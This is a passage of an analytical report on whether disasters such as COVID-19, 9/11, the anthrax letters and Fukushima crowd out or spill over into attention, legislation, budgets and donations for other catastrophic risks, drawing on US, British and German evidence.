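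Only five of the 20 areas' shares moved more than they typically do between comparable periods, so the 24% fall in the environment's share is weak evidence on its own. The total number of proposals also probably grew, so an area could lose share while receiving more proposals. The researchers counted 1,626 proposals from the start of 2014 to February 2021. Subtracting the 375 made during the pandemic leaves about 17 a month before it, compared with about 27 a month during it. At those rates, the number of environmental proposals would have risen by roughly a sixth, and immigration would have been the only area in the table to receive fewer proposals than before.

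That calculation is rough, because the baseline for the shares begins in 2016 and parliaments are often busier in the middle of a term than just after an election. It still casts doubt on whether the pandemic crowded much out of the Bundestag, apart from immigration. Even for immigration, 2016 to 2019 may have been a busy period because so many refugees had arrived in 2015, though immigration didn't meet Knill and Steinebach's test for unusually busy areas.

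They also asked whether neglected areas catch up after a crisis. COVID-19 was too recent to tell, so they examined what followed four economic crises in Germany, beginning in 1982, 1994, the early 2000s and 2008. Areas that lost attention during a crisis did no better in the next four years than areas that gained it. For example, if a parliament that normally considers 20 environmental bills a year considers only ten in a crisis year, then returns to 20 rather than rising to 30, it doesn't make up the missing ten.

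There were a few exceptions, and outside events contributed to each. The most striking was German environmental policy in the 1980s, which almost vanished from the agenda during the 1982 crisis and then took more than twice its usual share. Germans had noticed their forests dying, and both the Green Party and conservative parties close to farmers wanted action. Nuclear accidents have had similar effects on energy policy. So a risk that loses attention during one crisis may not regain it until a disaster occurs in its own domain.

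### A law about every catastrophe

None of these datasets has a category for catastrophic risk in general, so they would miss the best candidate for spillover from the pandemic. In the United States, DeLeo and colleagues counted how often members of Congress mentioned emerging diseases between 1995 and the summer of 2020. COVID-19 strongly affected the count, but in early 2021 they judged that the pandemic had not yet produced thorough lessons that would help with similar hazards in future.

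In June 2022, Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (U.S. Senate, 2022). The bill required the president to set up a committee of senior officials and to assess every global catastrophic and existential risk, and it defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction. Its examples went beyond severe pandemics to include nuclear war, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt climate change and threats from emerging technologies.

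The Senate's homeland security committee approved an amended version in August by voice vote. Congress then put the Act inside the annual defence authorisation law, which became law on 23 December 2022. This was a convenient way to pass it, since Congress approves a defence authorisation every year and the Act never had to win a separate vote on the floor. The U.S. Code, which collects federal laws in force, shows how much had changed since June:

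| | Bill, June 2022 | Law, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The president, with a new committee of senior officials | The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, consulting other agencies |
| Risk assessment | Once, within a year | Within a year, then every ten years |
| Forecast of whether risk will rise or fall | Next 30 years | Next 10 years |
| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | No |
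| Report on whether the government itself could keep working | Yes, with a proposed budget | No |
| Plan for meeting people's basic needs | A separate strategy, within a year | An annex to existing federal plans, with no deadline |

The law improved on the bill by requiring a repeated assessment, which can show whether risk is rising. Otherwise it was mostly weaker. It moved responsibility from the president to one department and dropped the Director of National Intelligence and the chair of the Federal Reserve from the list of officials involved.

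The report on plans to keep the government working had been a big part of the bill's appeal to people in defence. An opinion article in Breaking Defense had described such plans as the "last line of defense" and urged Congress to pass the bill as soon as possible. The final law includes the risk assessment that the article also called for, but not this report.

Neither the bill nor the law mentions AI by name, but both cover it through their references to intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the report that accompanied the bill, gives AI as an example of a technology that people could abuse with catastrophic results. The general wording proved useful because it covers technologies that few legislators were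 thinking about in 2022.

The committee's report also includes an estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, which projects what bills would cost. The office expected no direct spending and at most 500,000 dollars of effect on revenue over ten years. It didn't estimate what agencies would have to spend from their ordinary annual budgets to write assessments and run exercises, so the work may not be cheap. But the estimate does show that Congress attached no money to the law, which makes it weaker evidence of changed priorities than a law for which legislators had to give something up.

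### Did the pandemic cause the law?

The evidence that COVID-19 prompted the Act is mixed. Congress passed it in the third year of the pandemic, and "severe global pandemics" come first in its list of examples. But the committee's report never mentions COVID-19, which suggests that the pandemic was not the main reason for the law. The report refers to pandemics once, as one of several natural catastrophes. It supports the need for legislation with two general studies of global risk, one by the Global Challenges Foundation and one by the National Intelligence Council, which advises American intelligence leaders on long-term trends. Both appeared in 2021, so the pandemic may have influenced the law through them.

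The bill's planning assumptions resemble COVID-19 even less. Officials had to assume that transport, communications, energy, health care, water and finance were all damaged, that state and local governments were mostly unable to function, and that the armed forces were busy with a conflict or otherwise unable to help much. In 2020 the power stayed on and state governors ran much of the response. The assumptions fit a nuclear war or a huge attack on the power grid much better. Russia had invaded Ukraine four months before the senators introduced the bill, which probably made such events easier to imagine.

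The Federation of American Scientists, which backed the proposal, also listed pandemics alongside hurricanes, earthquakes and cyberattacks as recent events that had exposed governments' lack of preparation.

The pandemic probably made other legislators more willing to accept an idea that a small group of specialists already held. In Kingdon's terms, COVID-19 would have helped the problem and politics streams, while the proposal came from elsewhere. This is a weaker claim than saying that COVID-19 caused the law. Testing this explanation would require a similar bill from before 2020 that failed for lack of interest, or evidence from the senators' offices about why they wrote this one.

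Another law from the same month, the PREVENT Pandemics Act, responded directly to the pandemic. Senators Patty Murray and Richard Burr led it through the Senate's health committee, and it became law on 29 December 2022 as part of a large spending act. It created a pandemic office in the White House, made the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention subject to Senate confirmation, and included measures on medical supplies and disease surveillance. These measures all concern health. Some could help in other emergencies, since a laboratory that can quickly identify a new virus can also identify a biological weapon, but the Act does nothing about asteroids or nuclear war.

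Within one week, Congress passed a law limited to health, which set up a permanent office and changed who gets a powerful job, and a law covering several domains, which mostly ordered officials to study and plan.

### What became of the assessment and the plans

The first assessment was due by 23 December 2023. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) carried it out at RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the American government. RAND announced it on 31 October 2024, about ten months late (*Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, 2024). It was the first assessment of its kind from the Department of Homeland Security (Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*, 2024).

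RAND examined six threats, which New Space Economy's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* lists as AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Congress had ordered this official assessment two years earlier, in a law that did not mention AI by name. To the extent that the pandemic helped to pass that law, the inclusion of AI counts as spillover in attention, at least among officials and specialists.

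There is much less public evidence of the plans. The law requires the department to add an annex to each of the main federal emergency plans, explaining how the government would provide food, water, shelter and other basic needs after a catastrophe. The committee's version also required a national exercise to test this strategy within a year of the annex. Without a deadline for the annex, the department can delay it indefinitely, and can delay the exercise too if it is due only after the annex. PolicyRisk's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management*, updated in May 2026, describes the provisions as part of current law. But there is no clear public sign that the department has written the annexes or held the exercise, though some of this work may not be public.

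The ten-year interval is another weakness. After the first deadline in December 2023, the law requires no further assessment until December 2033. That may be fine for supervolcanoes, since the chance of an eruption hardly changes in a decade, but it is a very long time for AI. Officials who want an earlier update will have to initiate one themselves.

### General resilience in Britain

British politicians also responded to COVID-19 by looking at other dangers. In October 2020 the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament, appointed a committee on risk assessment and risk planning. The House sets up several such temporary committees each year, so appointing one was not a large commitment. The committee's report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), covered many kinds of emergency. It argued for general resilience because a government can't reliably predict which emergency will come next.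 This is close to the all-hazards approach, and a government can apply the lesson from a pandemic to floods or power cuts.

The government replied in spring 2022, when it was already working on a national resilience strategy that it had promised a year earlier. The Lords committee may have strengthened the strategy but didn't start it. That work led to the *UK Government Resilience Framework* of December 2022, which covers all kinds of emergency and sets out plans up to 2030. In it, the government created the post of head of resilience and promised Parliament an annual statement on risks.

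The British reforms changed officials' day-to-day work more than the American Act did, but they were administrative changes that required no new law, and ministers can reverse them without a vote. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 remained the basic law on emergencies.

In 2024 the first report of the official Covid inquiry concluded that the United Kingdom had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its planning had concentrated on influenza. The inquiry called for a simpler system for civil emergencies as a whole, with an independent statutory body to advise on it. The government's response in January 2025 promised a national pandemic exercise, which took place that autumn, but made no firm commitment to create the body that would advise on emergencies of all kinds.

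## Budgets after 9/11 and the anthrax letters

Budgets show more clearly than the unfunded 2022 law what legislators will give up for one risk when another has just struck. In the years after 9/11 and the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, the federal government spent many billions of dollars on counterterrorism. Like the emergency managers, microbiologists complained. They said the spending took grants away from research on ordinary diseases. Officials gave both groups much the same reply, that the money was new and much of it was also useful against other dangers.

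### FEMA before Hurricane Katrina

Under President Clinton, the head of FEMA reported directly to the president. That ended when FEMA joined the Department of Homeland Security, and a separate office took over its disaster preparedness work, leaving FEMA mainly to respond to disasters. In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina broke the levees around New Orleans and flooded most of the city, and federal help was slow and confused. Birkland argues that Washington's emphasis on terrorism had "significantly degraded the nation's ability to address natural disasters".

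Within weeks of the storm, the sociologist Charles Perrow made a similar case in *Using Organizations* (2005). He wrote that FEMA's total funds had risen slightly over the previous two years, but the part for natural disasters had shrunk while spending on counterterrorism soared. Experienced managers had also left. Perrow gave examples of security rules, meant to stop hijackers, that hindered the rescue. FEMA delayed the evacuation by air while it found the air marshals and screeners that post-9/11 rules required, and guards confiscated evacuees' emergency rations because the metal cans might contain explosives.

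However, Birkland says that FEMA's decline began before 9/11. The Bush administration ended Project Impact, a programme that helped towns reduce the damage from future disasters. Perrow notes that it announced this on the day in early 2001 when an earthquake shook the Puget Sound area, where Project Impact had helped to strengthen homes and schools. Congress also provided less money for mitigation (work done before a disaster to limit the damage) and made local governments pay a larger share. Project Impact ended before the attacks, so they can't have caused that, but they did lead to FEMA's move into the new department, the loss of the preparedness work and the conditions attached to grants.

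FEMA had neglected natural disasters once before. Under President Reagan, it concentrated on nuclear war and civil unrest, and developed an advanced communications network that its own disaster staff couldn't use because it was top secret. When Hurricane Andrew struck in 1992, the agency had to buy walkie-talkies from the electronics chain Radio Shack. This history supports Perrow's view that national security tends to displace disaster work when one agency does both. It also suggests that a president's priorities can cause this shift even without a disaster.

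It is also unclear whether a stronger FEMA would have coped with Katrina. Perrow considers it possible that the storm would have overwhelmed any agency, and Birkland concedes that it might have overwhelmed even the FEMA of the 1990s. In 2004, a year after FEMA moved into the Department of Homeland Security, it seemed to do reasonably well when four hurricanes hit Florida. Perrow suspects that the agency was already deteriorating and that only a storm as big as Katrina could expose it, but he also points out that Florida was a key state for the administration. He wanted much more research before settling the matter. The evidence that FEMA lost standing and morale is therefore stronger than the evidence that counterterrorism caused the failures in New Orleans.

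A separate agency, the Army Corps of Engineers, was responsible for the levees. For 2005 the Corps asked for 78 million dollars for its main flood-control project around New Orleans. The president proposed 30 million and Congress approved 36.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Diminished FEMA Scrambles to the Rescue*. The newspaper connected the shortfall to the priority that the White House gave to defence and national security. But it also reported that the project had been short of money under Clinton, so some of the gap would probably have existed without the attacks.

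### Grants for first responders

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined Department of Homeland Security (DHS) funding for first responders, such as police, fire crews and paramedics. According to its report *DHS' Efforts to Enhance First Responders' All-Hazards Capabilities Continue to Evolve* (2005), the department awarded state and local governments 11.3 billion dollars in four years, mostly to prepare for terrorism. In 2005 almost three of every four dollars went to three programmes explicitly about terrorism.

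Those shares are a real example of the problem with percentages that the earthquake budget illustrated. In 2001 Congress provided 130 million dollars in first-responder grants focused on terrorism and 103 million in grants for all hazards. In 2005 it provided 2.4 billion and 960 million. The all-hazards grants grew ninefold, although their share fell from 44% to 29%, which on its own would suggest crowding out. They would very probably not have grown so much without 9/11.

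Emergency managers still had grounds for complaint, because 715 million of the 960 million dollars went to fire departments. The main emergency management grant, which helps states plan for floods, earthquakes and other hazards, got 180 million. For 2006, the administration proposed adding 255 million dollars to the terrorism grants and cutting 240 million from the all-hazards grants. Although it was only a proposal, this nearly equal shift is stronger evidence of crowding out than anything in the previous four years.

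Counterterrorism money can also buy things that are useful in a flood. DHS had listed 36 capabilities the country needed, such as search and rescue, emergency communications and the ability to treat a sudden rush of patients. GAO found that 30 of them applied to every kind of emergency. The other six were mostly for preventing attacks, such as intelligence gathering. One expert told GAO that the Pentagon response on 9/11 consisted of five familiar jobs: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

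GAO's count of capabilities is the best argument that the all-hazards approach survived 9/11, but it doesn't measure spending. A county that spent its whole grant on chemical weapons detectors would have improved only one of the 36 capabilities, and that one is among the six that are no use in a hurricane. GAO was also rather generous in classifying some capabilities. It counted bomb disposal as all-hazards because police squads deal with explosives unrelated to terrorism. DHS derived the list of 36 from 15 scenarios, 12 of which were terrorist attacks.

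GAO also interviewed 69 police, fire, health and other departments in ten states. Of the 39 that answered a question about the Department of Homeland Security's training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these focused on all hazards. Officials wanted equipment they could use every week, partly to keep it from "rotting on the shelf", and most had found ordinary uses for what they received. GAO picked the departments for variety, so the proportions may not hold nationally.

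### Time spent on paperwork

Eric Holdeman, who ran emergency management in King County, Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that before 9/11 his office spent 75% of its time planning, training and holding exercises for natural hazards, mostly earthquakes. By 2005 that share had fallen to 25%, and administering homeland security grants took up the rest.

If the grants had let the county triple its staff, 25% of the new total would be as many hours as 75% of the old one. But Holdeman gave no sign that staffing had grown that much, and he said the county wouldn't be nearly ready for a big earthquake. The percentages are one official's estimate, and he was publicly criticising the government's treatment of FEMA that same week. His account is still plausible, because grants bring paperwork, and a million dollars' worth of radios doesn't give an office more hours for planning. The new money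 may have crowded out earthquake work because there was so much of it to administer.

### Three in four dollars, fourteen years later

The emphasis on terrorism lasted. About 75% of FEMA's preparedness grants in 2019 went to programmes with counterterrorism links, according to a later GAO analysis reported in Fortune's *FEMA spends more preparing for terrorism than hurricanes* (2020). These programmes received more than $1 billion, compared with $315 million for natural disasters. Hurricanes Florence and Michael, which together did over $50 billion of damage in 2018, hardly changed the priorities.

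The 75% for 2019 and the three in four for 2005 seem to measure different things. The 2005 figure counts grants to fire departments as all-hazards money, while the 2019 figure covers FEMA's three main preparedness programmes. Only one of those, the emergency management grant, has no terrorism requirement. If the 315 million dollars is that grant, the fair comparison for 2005 is 180 million for the same grant against 2.4 billion for the terrorism grants. On that basis the all-hazards share rose from about 7% to about 24%, mostly because the terrorism grants had shrunk by more than half.

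Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under President Obama, said that homeland security grants were flexible enough to build search-and-rescue teams that would be as helpful after a hurricane as after an attack. A spokeswoman for Florida's emergency managers said that many responders to Hurricane Michael had relied on equipment and training from the grants. Both accounts describe terrorism funding that also helped with natural disasters, although the two speakers had reasons to defend the programme. GAO's auditors still found long-standing gaps in local agencies' capabilities, and blamed them partly on the terrorism requirements.

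During COVID-19, unlike after 9/11, the government moved money out of natural disaster funding. In August 2020, after Congress failed to agree on another relief package, the Trump administration ordered FEMA to take $44 billion from its disaster relief fund to pay unemployment benefits. The hurricane season was on pace to be among the busiest on record, though Craig Fugate, a former FEMA administrator, didn't expect the agency to run out of money for its first response to a storm.

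### Biodefence and the microbiologists' letter

Federal spending on civilian biodefence, or protection against germs used as weapons, rose from 414 million dollars in 2001 to an estimated 7.6 billion in 2005. The 2005 figure included a one-off 2.5 billion for buying drugs and vaccines in later years. The change was especially quick at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American medical research. In February 2002 the administration proposed raising NIH's spending on bioterrorism from 274 million dollars to 1.75 billion in a single year, according to CIDRAP's *Proposed 2003 HHS budget includes a 45% boost in bioterrorism-related spending* (2002).

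Most of this money went to one part of NIH, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). In March 2005, more than 750 microbiologists argued in an open letter in *Science* that NIH was diverting money from germs that make many people ill to germs that hardly anyone catches. Soon afterwards, 77 NIH scientists made a similar complaint, as Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency*.

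The letter's signatories compared the number of grants in the five years from 1996 to 2000 with the number since. They counted grants mentioning germs that the government considered likely weapons, grants on model microbes (harmless or well-understood species that biologists use to learn how cells work) and grants on other microbes that cause disease. Their second period ended in January 2005 and covered only four years and four months, so the last column of this table compares grants per year.

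| Subject of the grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bioweapon agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other model microbes | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

One of NIAID's objections was that the periods were unequal. Correcting for this removes a good part of the fall, but a drop of almost a third in work on model microbes would still be serious.

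### What NIAID counted

NIAID replied within two weeks. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) relies mainly on budgets, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | NIAID, biodefence | NIAID, everything else | All of NIH except biodefence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 17,771 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 25,003 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 26,728 |

The right-hand column matters most because it gives some idea of what would have happened without the anthrax letters. Congress was already doubling NIH's budget when the letters arrived, so a rise in NIAID's other research doesn't show much by itself. If biodefence had been taking money from that research, the research should have grown more slowly than research elsewhere at NIH. Between 2000 and 2005 it grew by 52%, while all of NIH's non-biodefence research grew by 50%, which is good evidence against a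 large diversion of money.

NIAID also argued that the government had already decided to spend the money on biodefence, and would have given it to the Department of Defense or Homeland Security if NIH hadn't taken it. If so, the 1.5 billion dollars was never available for research on harmless bacteria. NIAID had an obvious interest in saying this, but the argument fits how quickly the money appeared after the letters.

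The grant counts are less reassuring. NIAID's non-biodefence grants rose from 3,168 in 2000 to 3,478 in 2003, then fell to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, while its biodefence grants rose from 82 to 887. NIAID attributed the fall to inflation while its budget was flat. But spending on non-biodefence grants still rose by 9% between 2003 and 2005, so the average grant grew by about 16%. That is a lot for two years of inflation, so something else must have contributed.

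The microbiologists' complaint could still be right despite these totals, because NIAID pays for research on AIDS, malaria, allergies and the immune system as well as bacteria. Its non-biodefence budget could easily grow by half while grants for studying how bacteria work became scarcer. NIAID also listed large increases for particular germs, such as 270% for *Salmonella* between 2000 and 2004, but *Salmonella* was on the list of germs eligible for biodefence money. These increases show that the biodefence programme was broad, which is a point in its favour, but not what happened to research outside it.

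### Which bacteria lost grants

NIAID's strongest objection was that the signatories had counted only grants handled by four of NIH's review panels. NIAID said that 21 panels were reviewing applications on bacterial physiology in 2000 and 30 by 2004, so a grant could drop out of the letter's count merely because a different panel had reviewed the application.

We can check this for the same four panels using NIH slides dated two months after the letter (NIH, 2005). Awards through the standing panels fell 46%, from 222 in 2000 to 119 in 2004. But NIH had also been sending more applications to temporary special panels attached to them. With those included, awards fell 12%, from 276 to 242. Awards for work on ordinary bacteria would have fallen by more than 12% if the special panels were approving a lot of biodefence work, but the slides don't show whether they were.

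Awards for general bacteriology and the study of fungi went from 157 to 156, while awards for the physiology and genetics of microbes fell from 119 to 86. The latter pay for work on model microbes, so the signatories were right that something was shrinking. However, most of these grants came from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which had little to do with biodefence. It accounted for 18 of the 33 lost awards, and NIAID for only five. The physiology awards also held up until 2003, when large sums for biodefence were already arriving, and dropped in 2004, after the doubling of NIH's budget had ended. NIH attributed the drop to the end of the doubling, and the timing fits.

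Both sides had real figures, and each had chosen a comparison that suited its case. The signatories counted grants in a narrow field, through panels whose workload was shrinking, over periods of different lengths. NIAID counted dollars across every disease it studied. In *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, published in *The Scientist*, Miller set out both sets of data and found them "certainly not a clear picture". The most likely reading is that biodefence added far more grants than other microbiology lost, and that tighter budgets across NIH explain more of the loss than the response to anthrax does.

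The signatories also worried that researchers would leave their fields, a loss that neither count measures. A microbiologist who switches to anthrax stops working on whatever came before, even if every budget grows. NIAID answered that such people still add to knowledge of infectious disease, and gave the example of influenza researchers who helped with SARS, the coronavirus epidemic of 2003, without harming research on influenza. That is a fair answer for one emergency, but training a microbiologist takes many years, so the supply is nearly fixed for a while.

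### A vaccine bill with no money attached

Biodefence did divert resources from other infectious diseases on a smaller scale, although NIAID denied it. Birmingham (2003), in *The growing pains of biodefense*, describes how the White House budget office told NIAID to develop a new anthrax vaccine and obtain 25 million doses. The administration had asked Congress for 250 million dollars for this, but Congress removed the money, insisting that NIH shouldn't be buying medicines. The instruction remained, and NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, called it "an unfunded mandate".

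The cost came to 233 million dollars over two years. Fauci took half of the first year's payment from biodefence and half from AIDS and other research, and planned to take all of the second year's from biodefence. To cover this, NIAID shortened new grants by six months, so a five-year project got four and a half years of funding. If the cost was split evenly between the two years, AIDS and other non-biodefence research lost about 58 million dollars, or 2.4% of its 2003 budget.

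The loss was small, but AIDS researchers were furious, and two members of Congress petitioned for the decision to be reversed. The institute had to find the money elsewhere because Congress had cancelled a payment but still required the work, not because anyone had decided that anthrax mattered more than AIDS. This kind of crowding out is easy to miss in the totals, since NIAID's other research still grew by almost 14% that year.

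### From anthrax to COVID-19

A decade later the biodefence budget had become more general, at least on paper. Sell and Watson (2013) found in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* that 88% of the 6.69 billion dollars proposed for civilian biodefence in 2014 was for programmes that also had other goals, such as research on infectious disease or helping hospitals handle a rush of patients. The other 12% was for programmes concerned solely with biological attacks, such as air sensors that detect germs. Since 2001 the share for programmes with several goals had been 82%.

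Sell and Watson put a programme's whole budget in the mixed category if it had any purpose beyond biodefence, even if biodefence was the main one, so the 88% includes some spending on biodefence itself. But they left out all-hazards programmes that didn't mention biodefence and money that was only for pandemic influenza, so the figure isn't high merely because they included a broad range of programmes.

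Some of this spending had a clear connection to later epidemics. By 2005 NIAID was using biodefence money to fund research on influenza and on the coronavirus that causes SARS, a close relative of the one that causes COVID-19. *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* traces another connection, from the anthrax letters to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). The letters led to Project BioShield, a 2004 law for developing and buying treatments against biological and other weapons. A 2006 law then covered emergencies "whether deliberate, accidental, or natural" and led to BARDA, whose mission includes pandemic influenza and new diseases. BARDA spent 959 million dollars on antibiotics between 2010 and 2019, and in 2020 it helped to pay for several COVID-19 vaccines. Such an agency would probably not have existed so early without the anthrax letters.

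Funding fell for the parts of the programme that would have helped hospitals and local health departments. The 2014 budget proposal put money for state and local public health preparedness 30% below its 2002 level and the hospital programme 46% below its 2006 level. It cut the hospital programme by another 122.5 million dollars while giving 250 million to Project BioShield, which buys products against deliberate attacks. In 2017 the president proposed cutting health security programmes by 9%, the largest cut in more than a decade, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *President's proposed FY2018 budget includes largest cut to health security programs* (2017).

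The anthrax letters probably helped the United States to get vaccines for COVID-19, but did much less to keep its hospitals ready. Laboratories and agencies that Congress had set up by law were still there 18 years later, while general preparedness depended on legislators renewing its funding each year after the fear had faded. It is impossible to say how many lives the biodefence programme saved through its help with vaccines, because no comparable country went through 2020 without it.

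### Donations after tornadoes and disaster appeals

Charitable gifts offer a simpler test, because donors can decide for themselves to give more. If people will give only a fixed amount, a disaster should take donations from other causes. Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, tested this with tornadoes, which strike suddenly and damage only a small part of a state.

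Deryugina and Marx used American tax records from 2002 to 2017, when 327 deadly tornadoes struck. The average one killed four people and did more than $50 million of damage. For each death, people who lived in the same state but more than 20 miles from the tornado's path gave about $2 million more to charity in total. Charities near the path received over $1 million more per death, and charities further away in the same state had no detectable losses. An earlier version of the paper ruled out a substitution rate above 16%, meaning that at most about 16 cents of each extra dollar came at the expense of those more distant charities.

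The tax records cover only people who itemise their deductions. They make up about 30% of households but give 84% of what individuals donate, so the result is more reliable for the total amount given than for the typical donor. The test for losses also covers only charities in the same state, so it would miss any gifts from Oklahoma that a cancer charity in New York lost.

Evidence from Britain supports the same conclusion for much bigger disasters. Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm followed individual donors in the weeks after six national appeals for disasters abroad between 2009 and 2014. According to Deryugina and Marx's summary, these donors didn't cut their gifts to other causes. The British study had no comparison group of people the appeals didn't reach, so it relied on comparing the weeks before and after. The tornado study had such a group, and the two designs are unlikely to share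 the same error.

In laboratory experiments, by contrast, a chance to give to one charity often reduces gifts to another. That may be because participants tend to divide the ten dollars a researcher has just given them, whereas donors at home can give to the Red Cross and spend less on restaurants. Survey results are consistent with the field studies. Nearly 80% of American households say that giving after disasters didn't affect their other giving, although people may not like to admit that it did. Deryugina and Marx quote a 2019 review that calls the wider evidence "decidedly mixed".

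Donors may also cut back on political giving. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* that Americans trade off gifts to charities against gifts to politicians. Their evidence includes Red Cross records and foreign natural disasters. An earthquake abroad might therefore leave an environmental charity's income unchanged but slightly reduce donations to a candidate who campaigns on the environment.

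Economic crises seem to hurt charities more than natural disasters do. The gifts Americans claimed on their taxes were unusually low from 2008 to 2013, during and after the financial crisis. Adjusted for inflation, they totaled $173 billion in 2009, compared with $226 billion in 2017. A disaster that also caused a long recession could reduce giving to every cause. The tornado and appeal studies covered members of the public, whereas charities that work on nuclear war or engineered pandemics often depend on a few large foundations. A foundation that pays out a set sum each year may be much less able than a household to add a new cause without dropping an old one.

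## What Chernobyl, Fukushima and mad cow disease changed beyond their own domains

The nuclear accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and Britain's epidemic of mad cow disease, were narrower disasters than 9/11 or COVID-19. Each frightened millions of people whose jobs and daily lives changed little, so there are fewer other explanations for any changes that followed in other domains.

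### Germans after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed more than 16,000 people in Japan and cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, where three reactors melted down. Goebel, Krekel and colleagues (2014), in *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action*, studied how the disaster affected opinion in Germany, more than 5,000 miles away. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that follows the same people over time. In 2011 interviewers happened to reach about half the panel before the accident and half after it. Because 10,089 of these people had also taken part in 2010, the researchers could compare how much answers had changed among those interviewed before the accident and those interviewed after it.

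| Share of Germans who | Change after the accident |
|---|---|
| Were very concerned about environmental protection | +6 to 7 points, from about 28% |
| Were very concerned about climate change | Rose |
| Called themselves very unwilling to take risks | +1.7 points, from about 11% |
| Supported the Green Party | +1.7 points |
| Were very concerned about jobs, health, the economy or crime | No detectable change |

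This is about as good as evidence on a real disaster gets, because nobody could have chosen an interview date in anticipation of the accident. The same calculation for March 2010 and March 2012 also showed no change.

The last row is hard to explain with either affect generalization or the finite pool of worry. Germans should have worried more about crime and their health if fear spread to any danger, as Johnson and Tversky's experiment suggested, and less if worry were a fixed quantity. Perhaps only a very large shock draws worry away from other risks, which would explain why anxiety about food additives fell in Japan.

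It is debatable whether the rise in environmental concern counts as spillover. Many Germans see reactors as an environmental problem, so some of the rise was probably fear of reactors. In a poll three days after the accident, 70% thought something similar could happen in Germany. Concern also rose most among people living 50 to 80 kilometres from a reactor.

The rise in climate concern is harder to explain away, since running reactors emit no greenhouse gases. Goebel and colleagues suggest that the accident may have made people think more about the environment in general or expect coal to replace nuclear power, or that people simply confused the nuclear and climate issues. Fear of coal fits badly with the fall in climate concern once the government announced that the reactors would close for good. But the government had also promised a huge expansion of renewable energy, which may have reassured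 people.

The change in attitudes to risk looks like the broadest effect, but it is fragile because it appears only among people who put themselves in the bottom two of 11 categories for willingness to take risks. Goebel and colleagues found no increase in the larger group who were merely risk averse.

The Greens' small gain could have affected other policy areas too, because a party that takes office brings all its policies with it. Two weeks after the Fukushima accident, an election in Baden-Württemberg led to Germany's first Green-led state government. In Switzerland and Britain, though, Green support rose only among people living near reactors.

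### Calming worry with a law

The share of Germans who were very concerned about the environment fell by 8 to 9 percentage points after 30 May 2011, when the government announced a permanent phase-out of nuclear power. Goebel and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the announcement. If they are right, acting quickly on the risk that caused the alarm also reduces worry that has spread to related risks, which leaves supporters of other reforms less time than they might think.

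However, concern had begun to slip about six weeks after Fukushima, as news coverage was fading. Goebel and colleagues respond by comparing Fukushima with Chernobyl. In 1986 the share of people who were very concerned jumped by 10 to 12 points. The government announced no phase-out, and concern was still 4 to 10 points higher over the next three years, even though coverage in a leading newspaper faded equally fast after both accidents. But fallout from Chernobyl reached German farms and playgrounds, giving people a reason to stay worried that they didn't have in 2011.

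### The cost of Germany's exit

Merkel's government had extended the lives of Germany's reactors as recently as September 2010. Three days after the Fukushima accident, it ordered the eight oldest to shut down while reactor specialists reviewed their safety. The specialists concluded that the same accident was virtually impossible in Germany. But a separate ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade, and on 30 June parliament agreed by 513 votes out of 600.

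In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated what replaced the lost electricity. They trained a machine learning model on hourly power plant data from 2010 to 2019 to predict what each plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imported electricity filled most of the gap. They put the cost at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution caused by burning more coal. Wholesale electricity prices also rose (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*).

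Germans breathed more air pollution, which could have happened without the issue losing any attention, law or money to nuclear safety. A country can therefore show no change in any of the four outcomes for a neighbouring risk while its people become more exposed to that risk.

The size of the cost is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), put it at about 12 billion dollars a year. The benefit of avoiding an accident is even harder to estimate, though Jarvis and colleagues think policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger to justify the phase-out. Germans seem to have disagreed, since 81% supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey that Deschenes cites. Deschenes suggests that a reactor accident is easy to picture, while a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular power station.

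Japan also stopped its reactors, and burned more fossil fuel at a higher price. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi studied whether higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less and caused more deaths in cold weather. They compare those deaths with the accident's toll, an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Deaths from higher prices would probably exceed that total within four years if the effect they measured holds across the whole country, which is a big assumption. Most of the deaths on both sides of this comparison came from precautions rather than radiation.

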